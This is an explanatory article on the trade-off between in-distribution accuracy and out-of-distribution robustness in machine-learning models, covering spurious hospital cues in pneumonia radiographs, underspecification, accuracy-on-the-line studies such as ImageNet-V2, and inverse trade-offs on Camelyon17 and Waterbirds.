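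In the table, the network trained on images from both hospitals has an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's images separately. The single-hospital networks scored about the same on those images, so training on both hospitals hadn't made the network much better at finding pneumonia. In the pooled data, about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with only about 20% of the other images. A network can therefore correctly rank most pairs of a pneumonia image and another image by identifying the hospital each came from. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the image and scored each patient by the hospital's pneumonia rate, and it had an AUC of 0.861.

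A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but the network didn't need it, because most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai images came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and made no errors on 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for one hospital can pick up spurious features.

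This shows that the hospital is easy to recognise, but it doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used that information. To test this, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, each with half from each hospital and 5% pneumonia overall, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
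|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When a patient's hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the network did equally well at the hospitals it was trained on and in Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the network's score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The rise is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The fall is less certain because the 95% confidence interval for the most extreme group (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the balanced group's (0.645 to 0.819), although all four unbalanced groups scored below the balanced one.

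Some of the loss between hospitals may come from causes other than spurious features. Images from Mount Sinai were labeled positive whenever the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals, so some of the difference is concept shift. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, 0.815, even though the hospital was a strong cue in its training data. The variety of images may have helped more than the cue hurt, but it is hard to be sure with 39 cases.

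Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on which settings are considered. Zech and colleagues point out that many NIH images of a collapsed lung also show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that relies on the tube might do well at many hospitals but be of little use in an emergency department, where patients don't have the tube yet.

### Underspecification

In the regression, using the cue that may not last lowers the training error, so doing well in training conflicts with doing well after the cue fails. D'Amour and colleagues argue that many failures come instead from underspecification, which means that many models fit the training setting equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

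A small change to the regression shows this. Suppose that in training the second measurement, s, is an exact copy of the first, c, including its noise. Any weights that add up to ½ then give the same predictions, with a training error of 0.50. In the new setting, s is pure noise with the same variance as before. A model with all its weight on c still has an error of 0.50, but the error rises to 0.75 if the weight is split evenly between c and s, and to 1.50 if it is all on s.

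Here, the best model for the new setting is also one of the best in training, so there's no trade-off. But ERM doesn't favor it over others with the same training error. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. When the two features are identical, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so any initial difference between them remains. The random starting values therefore determine the model's error in the new setting.

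D'Amour and colleagues found this with cameras. They fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies differed only in their random starting values for fine-tuning. The training photographs came from four types of camera. On photographs from a fifth type, the AUC varied more from copy to copy than on the standard test. Some of that extra variation could come from the smaller sample, which had 287 photographs against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check suggested that sample size didn't explain all of it (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities of disease on all four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one.

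If the only cause were a spurious feature that lowers the training error, all ten copies should have learned it and failed in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues propose using this test to tell the two causes apart. A similar drop in accuracy across identically trained models suggests a conflict between the settings, while drops that vary from model to model suggest underspecification.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different random starting values. On ordinary photographs the copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was not a useful predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. The starting values therefore affected accuracy over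 twenty times as much after the shift. But the loss shared by all the copies was much larger. The average fell by 56 points, and choosing the best copy would recover only a small part of that. The copies also varied much less under some other kinds of damage, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for changes in brightness. D'Amour and colleagues regard such experiments as conservative, because retraining with new starting values explores only some of the models that fit the training data equally well.

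When a model is underspecified, someone can test several copies on the new camera and keep the best one without losing accuracy on the old cameras. But if a spurious feature lowers the training error, dropping it makes the model less accurate on the old cameras.

### Why a model that performs evenly may score lower in each setting

The regression already shows part of this loss in accuracy. The core-only model performs evenly across settings because it ignores a usable cue, but this raises its squared error in the training setting from 0.33 to 0.50. More training data would not close the gap, because 0.50 is the lowest error any model can achieve with the core feature alone.

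A model can also be trained on several settings at once. Suppose half the training examples come from a setting with a = 1 and half from one with a = 0, where s is only noise, and the examples are not labelled by setting. The weights that minimise the average error are 5/11 for the core feature and 2/11 for the spurious one.

| Training examples | Error at a = 1 | Error at a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a = 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
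| Only a = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half from each | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Half from each, with the setting as an input | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Of the three models that don't take the setting as an input, the one trained on both settings has the lowest average error, but in each setting the specialist beats it. This is because it gives s too little weight for one setting and too much for the other. The gap between its error and the specialist's grows as the settings differ more. With half the examples from a = 1 and half from a = −1, the cue cancels out on average, so its best weight is zero and the model's error is 0.50 in both settings, compared with 0.33 for a specialist.

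Telling the model the setting removes this loss of accuracy, as the last row of the table shows. It did the same for the two customers who disagreed about faces on posters. But this only works for settings that were in the training data. There is also a risk that the model will rely too much on the setting. In the radiograph example, a network that can identify the hospital can adjust to each hospital it was trained on, but it can also use the hospital's identity instead of the appearance of the lungs.

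Limited data and limited capacity can worsen the trade-off. If a developer can afford to label 10,000 photographs and takes half of them at night, the detector has only 5,000 daytime photographs to learn from. In a network of fixed size, parameters needed for grainy night pictures may not be available for fine daytime detail. Fine-tuning a pretrained network on one setting can also damage features it needed in others.

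The error added by limited data shrinks as the training set grows, unlike the error added by forgoing a cue. In the regression, if y and the noise are normally distributed, estimating the two weights from 100 training examples adds about 0.007 to the error compared with knowing them exactly, and estimating them from 50 adds about 0.014. Both are small next to 0.17. Real networks have millions of weights and need far more examples, so the added error can be larger, but it doesn't have to be. The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals had the same number of parameters as the networks trained on only one. It scored 0.733 at NIH, compared with 0.750 for the network trained only there, and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, compared with 0.802. The confidence intervals overlap widely at both hospitals. However, the joint network trained on all the images from each hospital, so this is evidence about sharing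 capacity, not about dividing a fixed amount of data.

### Do causal features remove the conflict?

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that robustness and accuracy conflict because models treat all correlations alike. Every correlation a model uses improves its accuracy in the training setting, including those that break when the setting changes, but robustness requires predictions that keep working across settings. They propose identifying which features cause the answer and relying on those. Causes should stay predictive when the hospital or camera changes, while features that are only correlated with the answer often won't. They would therefore judge a model more by its interventional accuracy, which is its accuracy on the data that would result from such changes, than by its accuracy on data like the training set.

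By that standard, the core-only model in the regression does well. If a is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, the two-feature model has an average error of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the core-only model. In the worst setting, the two-feature model's error is 1.22, and the core-only model's is still 0.50.

In training, however, the core-only model still has the higher error, 0.50 against 0.33. The causal argument gives a reason to accept that loss but doesn't remove it. Whether accepting it is wise depends on which changes are likely. If *a* varied only between 0.5 and 1, the two-feature model would average an error of 0.40, and dropping the cue would be a mistake. Binkyte and colleagues write of conflicts that causal knowledge can soften or resolve, and describe the method as a change in what training should optimise. "Resolve" is too strong for this case, unless one has already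 decided that accuracy in the training setting doesn't matter for its own sake.

It is also hard to know which feature to keep. In the regression's training data, c and s are statistically interchangeable, so no algorithm could tell from those data alone that s is the one that may fail. That would take examples from a setting with a different a, or someone who knows how the measurements arise. Binkyte and colleagues accept this, and note that training on several settings doesn't help if they all share the same misleading correlation. The regression requires the relation between the feature and the answer to stay the same across settings, whichever causes the other. A safe feature therefore doesn't have to be a cause of the answer. Pneumonia causes the shadow on a radiograph, for example, and the network should use the shadow to detect pneumonia.

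Binkyte and colleagues simulated 6,000 patients at three hospitals and predicted whether each would be readmitted within 30 days. Their causal model used only a laboratory measurement and the identity of the hospital. It excluded age and insurance type for fairness, and it also excluded an imaging artefact that differed between hospitals but had no effect on readmission. This model was the most accurate of the five methods on test patients from all three hospitals. On a hospital held out of training, a method that trained on additional simulated hospitals with different artefacts did best, and it didn't require full knowledge of the causal relationships.

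The causal model appeared to gain robustness without losing accuracy, but the comparison was uneven because only that model received the hospital's identity as an input. The other methods had to infer the hospital from the artefact, which is a noisy sign of it, and in the simulation the hospital's policies do affect readmission. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that practitioners need a causal analysis to know to include the hospital. Still, once the hospital is known, the artefact adds no information about readmission, so the simulation's design ensured that leaving it out would not reduce accuracy. In the regression, leaving out the spurious feature does reduce accuracy, because that feature adds information about y.

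The conflict nearly disappears when the core feature is precise enough. If the noise in c had variance 0.01 instead of 1, the core-only model would have a training error of 0.0099 and the two-feature model 0.0098. ERM would give the spurious feature a weight of only about 0.01, and even if the cue reversed, the error would rise only to 0.0106. D'Amour and colleagues think many perception tasks are like this, since the relevant part of the image is usually enough to determine the answer. That is probably true for a large, sharp face in daylight, but a spurious cue can add much more information when the face is ten pixels wide in a dark street.

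## Are more accurate models usually less robust?

The regression in the previous section shows that a more accurate model can do worse in a new setting, but not how often this happens with real models and photographs. Researchers have run hundreds or thousands of models on pairs of tests, one in-distribution (ID) and one out-of-distribution (OOD). Models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too, so more accurate models are usually more robust if robustness means OOD accuracy. The relation is much tighter for some kinds of data than for others.

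### A second test for ImageNet

For almost ten years, developers compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test photographs. By keeping whatever scored best, they may have gradually tuned their models to those photographs. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set in the same way as the first for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. If such tuning explained the newer models' higher scores, those models should have done little or no better than older ones on the new photographs.

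To build ImageNet-V2, a new test of 10,000 pictures, researchers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had, for pictures uploaded at around the same time as ImageNet's. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to look at grids of 48 pictures and select the ones that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. For each of the 1,000 kinds of object, the researchers drew ten pictures with about the same mix of selection frequencies as the original test, and removed any with wrong labels.

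Every model did worse on it, typically by about 11 to 14 points:

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 → 65 |

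But the order barely changed, and a straight line describes the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If models had gained accuracy by being tuned to the old pictures, their gains on the new test would have been smaller than their gains on the original. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, each extra point on the original test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one.

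The order is less reliable among models with nearly equal scores. For example, NASNet overtook PNASNet, which had led by only 0.4 points. Close scores may also explain some of the changes in rank among the face detectors in Wang and colleagues' test, though probably not all of RetinaFace's fall from first to last.

Recht and colleagues suspected that their new pictures were slightly harder, so they made two more tests from the same pool. On the pictures that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. On pictures that at least 70% of workers selected, it was 3.2 points lower, compared with 11.8 points lower on ImageNet-V2. All three tests had correct labels, and on each one the models fell close to a line when their accuracy was plotted against their accuracy on the original test.

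In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a statistical bias in the attempt to match selection frequencies. After measuring the frequencies again and correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 percentage points of accuracy lost on ImageNet-V2 remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from harder pictures, not from models tuned to the old test.

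### Thousands of models on one plot

ImageNet-V2 is a mild distribution shift, since its pictures come from the same website and the same years as the originals. Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern under larger shifts in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations on them and on copies saved during training. The models included modern neural networks and much older methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a picture the label of the training pictures most similar to it. They plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis.

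The axes don't show ordinary percentages. An improvement from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while an improvement from 98% to 99% removes half of them, yet both are one point. The probit scale stretches the ends of the range to allow for this. It replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is less than z:

| Accuracy | 15.9% | 50% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
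|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit value | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a new camera lowers every classifier's accuracy by exactly one unit on the probit scale. A classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 84.1%, one with 84.1% falls to 50%, and one with 50% falls to 15.9%. These drops are about 14, 34 and 34 percentage points, so a plot of new accuracy against old accuracy is curved in ordinary percentages, but the same three models lie on a straight line when both axes use the probit scale.

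Something close to this happened with ImageNet-V2. Every model in the first table, from Fisher vectors to PNASNet, lost between 0.31 and 0.36 probit units. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) compares ordinary percentages with the probit scale for 66 models. The largest deviation from the line is 4.4 points in ordinary percentages and one point on the probit scale.

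The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in OOD performance that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means that every model is exactly on the line. Miller and colleagues report these values on the probit scale, among others:

| Training setting | New setting | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
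| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with digital fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn objects | The same objects in other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Camera traps, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

For the satellite images, the OOD score is accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst. Models that were more accurate in the training setting also scored higher on this measure later, so the linear trend there holds for worst-group accuracy as well as average accuracy.

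The camera-trap photographs come from *WILDS*, where Koh and colleagues measured the drop in performance on unfamiliar cameras. New cameras differ in angle, lighting and background, so of these tests, this one is the most like using a face detector in a new place. It also has the weakest fit. Models pretrained on ImageNet formed one line, and models trained only on camera-trap pictures formed another, much looser one. The R² is 0.536, so performance on familiar cameras accounts for only about half the variation in performance on new ones.

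Pretraining also improved results on satellite images, but there the pretrained models stayed on the same line as the others. Miller and colleagues think viewpoints may explain the difference, though they did not test this. ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which could help with images from a camera mounted in an unusual position but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

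Some changes to the images showed no clear linear trend, including ordinary random noise on CIFAR-10 (an R² of only 0.44) and a switch to tissue slides from a new hospital.

### What moves a model along the line

Miller and colleagues also varied one thing at a time to see how it affected a model. They trained CIFAR-10 models on between 1% and 80% of the training images, tested networks after every pass through the data, and changed settings such as model size and the training algorithm. In each case, the models stayed on the same line as before, with an R² of 0.99.

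More data of the same kind, longer training and better tuning raised ID accuracy and accuracy on the new test together. A large network stopped early in training does about as well on the new test as a small, fully trained one with the same ID accuracy. The same pattern held for satellite images and three other pairs of datasets. This is direct evidence against the intervention claim for these changes.

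The camera-trap results were again less consistent. Among fine-tuned models, the relation between the two scores seemed to depend on the strength of weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small. A developer therefore could not assume that tuning would only move the model along the line.

### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

When better models do better everywhere, a method that raises OOD accuracy may simply have made the model better in general. Effective robustness separates the two. Taori and colleagues define it as

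effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

where β is the OOD accuracy that the line gives for a standard model with the same ID accuracy. On the ImageNet-V2 line above, a model with 80% on the original test should get 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new one. If it gets 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points. (Taori and colleagues fit the line on the logit scale, a close relative of the probit.)

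High effective robustness alone doesn't make a classifier useful. Suppose the classifier that scored 97.7% on the old camera and 84.1% on the new one guessed at random on half the pictures. With a thousand possible answers, guesses are almost never right, so its accuracies would fall to about 49% and 42%. The line gives only 15% on the new camera for a classifier with 49% on the old one, so this classifier would have an effective robustness of 27 points, despite being far less accurate than before on both cameras. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy compared with the same model without the modification, which here is −42 points. A useful method should have both effective and relative robustness above zero.

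Some recent work defines effective robustness differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and notes that the two definitions can disagree when models differ in ID accuracy. They disagree on ImageNet-V2, where PNASNet looks more robust by the ratio because it keeps 87% of its original accuracy, compared with 78% for AlexNet. But AlexNet is 1.5 points above the line and PNASNet is only 0.4 above it. The ratio still favors models with higher ID accuracy, which the original definition was meant to prevent.

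Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 78 standard ones trained only on ImageNet, 86 that used some method meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. Seven of the shifts were natural, meaning the test images were unaltered photographs or video frames. On the four that used a separately collected dataset, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy well, and few methods for increasing robustness raised a model's OOD accuracy clearly above that prediction.

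Training on more data helped most, but only slightly. On these four shifts, a network trained on 11,000 kinds of object instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. A network trained on 300 million pictures collected by Google had −0.23. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

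Training on more pictures doesn't seem to improve effective robustness by itself. When the researchers trained on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but the models stayed on the line. Cutting the number of classes didn't change effective robustness either. They suggest that a larger collection may help because it is more varied or better labelled, but their experiments don't settle this.

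Robustness to digital corruptions poorly predicted robustness to natural shifts. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness to corruptions such as noise, blur and artificial snow had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. A likely reason is that corruptions change the pixels but not the scene, while new photographs have different objects, backgrounds and compositions. A network can learn to ignore grain without learning to recognize objects from unfamiliar angles. Accuracy under some corruptions, such as brightness changes and blur, did track accuracy on new photographs, but training on those corruptions gave models little effective robustness on the new datasets.

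This fits Baek and colleagues' finding that combining AugMix and DeepAugment did not help with a real camera. But the combination helped on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Digital alterations can help with some natural shifts, but success on a corruption benchmark doesn't show which ones.

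### Four patterns in 172 pairs of datasets

All these lines come from a fairly small number of datasets. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, looked at many more. They took nine kinds of network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned more than 31,000 copies, each on a single dataset, sometimes with as few as ten pictures per class. Testing each copy on other datasets with the same labels gave 172 pairs of an ID and an OOD dataset. They describe four typical patterns:

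- **A rising line**, as in the earlier studies. It appeared on only some of the pairs and was not the typical case.
- **A vertical line.** The models had almost the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, but very different OOD accuracies. This is underspecification.
- **A flat line near zero.** The models differed in ID accuracy, but none of what they had learned carried over to the new data.
- **A shapeless cloud**, with hardly any relation between the two accuracies.

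They reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Teney and colleagues, who proved the theorem about spurious features, however, found that robustness tended to fall as accuracy rose in some real data.

Wenzel and colleagues conclude that maximising ID accuracy is still a good way to maximise OOD accuracy. This is reasonable advice when the two rise together. For the other patterns, it probably does no harm but doesn't help much. If ten detectors all score 99% in the shop where they were trained but between 50% and 95% in the car park, a buyer can't use the shop scores to choose between them.

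They also compared ID accuracy with other predictors of OOD accuracy. Of everything they could measure without a second dataset, including resistance to corruptions and to deliberate attacks, ID accuracy was the best predictor. Accuracy on a different OOD dataset was better still. Scores on digitally corrupted pictures mostly rose and fell with ID accuracy and added little to its predictive power, which agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding.

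### Why would models fall on a line?

Recht and colleagues give a simple model that produces one. Each picture has a difficulty t and each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − t). If the difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy is (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), a straight-line function of skill. This holds for both tests, so accuracy on one is a straight-line function of accuracy on the other. If the difficulties are equally spread in the two tests, the slope is 1, and a harder test lowers every classifier's accuracy by the same number of probit units, as with the imaginary camera above.

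Recht and colleagues offer this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It describes each classifier by a single number, so it can't represent one that is good by day and bad by night, and this rules out the trade-off by assumption.

Mania and Sra start with which pictures each model classifies correctly, something that can be checked. Suppose three classifiers have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each is right on every picture that a weaker one gets right. All three are right on 60% of the pictures, only the better two on another 10%, only the best on another 10%, and none on the last 20%. If a new setting changes only the sizes of these groups, their accuracy ranking can't reverse, because a better classifier is still right wherever a weaker one is.

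This condition preserves the ranking but doesn't guarantee that the accuracies fall on a line. If the groups became 50%, 40%, 0% and 10%, the accuracies would be 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle classifier would be 20 points above the line through the other two. Mania and Sra therefore add a second condition, that the shift must not change the groups too much. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, no relevant group grew by more than 38% or shrank by more than 31%, give or take less than one percentage point. They prove that, for shifts of that size, the middle classifier is at most 5.5 points from the line.

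The overlap in which examples the classifiers get right matters just as much. If the three classifiers made their mistakes independently, a shift of the same size could change their accuracies from 60%, 70% and 80% to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The middle classifier would then be less accurate than the one that started at 60%, and it would fall 16 points below the line through the other two.

When a real ImageNet model classifies a picture correctly, a more accurate model usually does too. Mania and Sra compared every pair among 66 models and found that the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on less than 9% of pictures. For about three quarters of the pairs, the figure was less than 5%. They don't know why the models are so alike, but it could be because of shared training data, similar designs or something else.

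This explanation also suggests that we should expect exceptions when models get different pictures right, as a detector tuned to daylight and one trained for all conditions are likely to do. Neither the line nor the ranking is guaranteed to hold then. Mania and Sra guess that this is why CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, did better on ImageNet-V2 than the line predicts, but they did not test it.

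Whether a line appears also depends on the kind of shift. Miller and colleagues worked out a simple mathematical case in which it appears only if the new data vary in the same pattern as the old. They checked this with the noisy CIFAR-10 pictures. R² was 0.44 when the noise was independent for each pixel, and rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real photographs.

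### Do the lines hold for newer models?

Most of the classifiers in these studies trained on ImageNet or a smaller dataset. Newer vision models learn from huge collections of web images, which makes the experiment harder to repeat. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that the familiar out-of-distribution (OOD) tests were designed to differ from ImageNet. They may not differ much from what a web-trained model has already seen.

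*CNS-Bench* (2025) altered pictures by gradually increasing amounts and again found that ID and OOD accuracy are correlated. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones. In one family of classifiers, DeiT3, this was because the larger models were more accurate to begin with. After controlling for ID accuracy, the study found a negative correlation (−0.36) between size and OOD accuracy.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), the largest study here of language models, used more than 6,000 saved copies of models to compare loss on general text with loss on tasks such as science questions. Loss is lower when a model gives the right text a higher probability. The results followed smooth curves. Changing the size of the model or the training settings had little or no effect on the curve, and even replacing a transformer, the usual design, with a quite different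 one called Mamba moved it only slightly. Changing the pretraining text moved it a lot. This is much like the result for images, where the training data was one of the few choices that could lift a model off the line.

This test is not quite the same, though, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues had no matched pairs of ID and OOD data. The models they trained themselves also had about 420 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. And a lower loss doesn't always mean more right answers. On one set of hard science questions, a Mamba model's loss followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

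*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats it as established that language models with better in-domain performance tend to do better on other data, and removes this effect before comparing OOD tests. The pattern has held in newer settings, but no study has tested it on the most capable and widely used current models as thoroughly as Miller and colleagues tested earlier ones.

### What a line leaves open

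A highly accurate model can still lose a lot of accuracy on new data. Of the models Recht and colleagues tested, PNASNet did best on the original test, but its error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8% on the new one. *OODBench* (2026) tested ten leading vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and all of them did much worse on its out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures. One model's accuracy fell from 87.75% to 47.23% on questions where guessing gives 50%.

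If robustness means a small drop in accuracy between the two tests, a rising line also doesn't rule out a trade-off. A model can score higher than another on both tests and still lose more points, as in Taori and colleagues' example of two models. On ImageNet-V2 the slope was slightly above one, so the drop tended to shrink as accuracy rose. With a slope below one, the drop would tend to grow.

A developer also cannot use the line to predict what a new kind of change will do. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, more training data of the same kind moved models along the line, but different training data can have a different effect. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on questions about images in which a spurious feature tends to mislead the model. The more of these questions the fine-tuning data contained, the better both models did on new kinds of misleading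 question, and the worse they did on questions without a misleading feature.

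## When does higher accuracy in one setting mean lower accuracy in another?

Tumour detection in tissue slides is one task where higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy can come with lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Camelyon17, one of the datasets in *WILDS*, consists of small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, which a model has to classify by whether they show a tumour. The hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, so similar tissue can look different from one hospital to the next. Koh and colleagues trained ten copies of a network called DenseNet-121 on images from some of the hospitals, each from different random starting values. The copies had similar ID accuracy but differed in accuracy at an unseen hospital, which is called underspecification. Teney and colleagues then examined each copy separately and found that, among classifiers built on the same network,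 those that did better at the training hospitals often did worse at the unseen one.

### A thousand classifiers on ten frozen networks

Most layers of DenseNet-121 turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer combines these into a score for each answer. Teney and colleagues retrained only the last layer, starting from random values, by empirical risk minimisation (ERM) for 1 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data). Using ten networks, ten random seeds and ten training lengths, they produced 1,000 classifiers.

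Teney and colleagues plotted out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy against in-distribution (ID) accuracy separately for each network. The random seed made little difference, but the number of epochs did. In nearly all the plots the points sloped downwards, meaning that classifiers with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The effect is small. The classifiers' ID accuracies are so close together that the slope is hard to see without enlarging the plots, and the paper gives no correlation coefficients.

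To cover a wider range, they also trained classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same features:

total loss = classification loss + 10 · similarity penalty

The penalty compares the classifiers' gradients. A gradient lists how much a classifier's score for its chosen answer would rise if each feature rose slightly. For every training image and every pair of classifiers, the penalty multiplies the two gradients feature by feature and adds up the results. With only two features, if both classifiers rely on the first, each has the gradient (1, 0), and the pair adds 1 to the penalty. If one relies on the second feature instead, its gradient is (0, 1), and the pair adds nothing. Training with the penalty therefore produces some classifiers that use features ERM would give little weight to.

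These 24,000 classifiers varied much more in accuracy, and the downward slope became obvious. For some networks, out-of-distribution accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a peak and then fell. Other plots had no clear shape. The results were similar on data from a second unseen hospital.

The classifiers in each plot share every layer but the last, so this experiment comes closer to testing the intervention claim than a comparison of unrelated models does. It doesn't support the impossibility claim, since Teney and colleagues point out that other teams, who built extra knowledge about the task into training, have beaten both the highest ID and OOD accuracies in this experiment.

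### Waterbirds and four other datasets

Teney and colleagues repeated the test on five more datasets. The best known is Waterbirds, made by placing images of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. The background matches the bird in most training images, so it is a useful cue, but this relation no longer holds in the test images. Models are usually scored by worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. A model that relies mainly on the background will do badly on waterbirds in front of land, for example, even if its average accuracy is high.

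| Dataset | Task | How robustness is measured | Relation between ID accuracy and robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Worst-group accuracy | Clear trade-off |
| WildTime-arXiv | Sort abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories | Accuracy in another time period | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Worst-group accuracy | Trade-off after fine-tuning, almost none when only the last layer is trained |
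| WildTime-Yearbook | Male or female, from a school portrait | Average and worst-period accuracy in another time period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Will the patient soon return to hospital? | Accuracy in another time period | Mostly rising |

Teney and colleagues count the first four as cases of the inverse pattern. Yearbook is a weak case, because a developer who chose the model with the highest ID accuracy would lose very little. They reply that researchers compete over small differences among the best models.

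The models in these five experiments were trained with ERM or one of a few other common methods, such as giving each class equal weight, and never with the similarity penalty. Teney and colleagues recorded both accuracies after every epoch. On Waterbirds and WildTime-arXiv, the epoch with the highest ID accuracy was often not the one with the highest OOD accuracy. The usual practice of stopping when ID accuracy peaks would therefore often miss the version of the model that is most accurate in the new setting.

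### Did earlier studies miss the pattern?

Teney and colleagues think that studies reporting no trade-off, such as the one by Wenzel and colleagues, could miss one because of how they chose their models. Researchers often keep only the version of each model with the best in-distribution (ID) accuracy, or train every model for the same number of epochs. Either choice can leave a set of models with nearly equal ID accuracy, which makes it hard to see whether out-of-distribution accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises.

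They showed this with their own results by keeping only the ERM classifiers trained for 10 epochs and plotting all ten networks together. The downward slopes disappeared, leaving a vertical line like one of Wenzel and colleagues' four patterns. They also criticise a benchmark study that tuned every method for ID accuracy, ended up with all of them at 98–99%, and then reported no correlation in either direction.

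The demonstration shows that a study can hide a trade-off this way, but not how many studies have. The clearest slopes on Camelyon17 came from classifiers that a developer would not normally train. Teney and colleagues also chose the group size and penalty strength because these settings gave a wide range of ID accuracies. The classifiers do show that the frozen networks contained features that worked better at the new hospital than those ERM relied on. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training, where the slope was slight.

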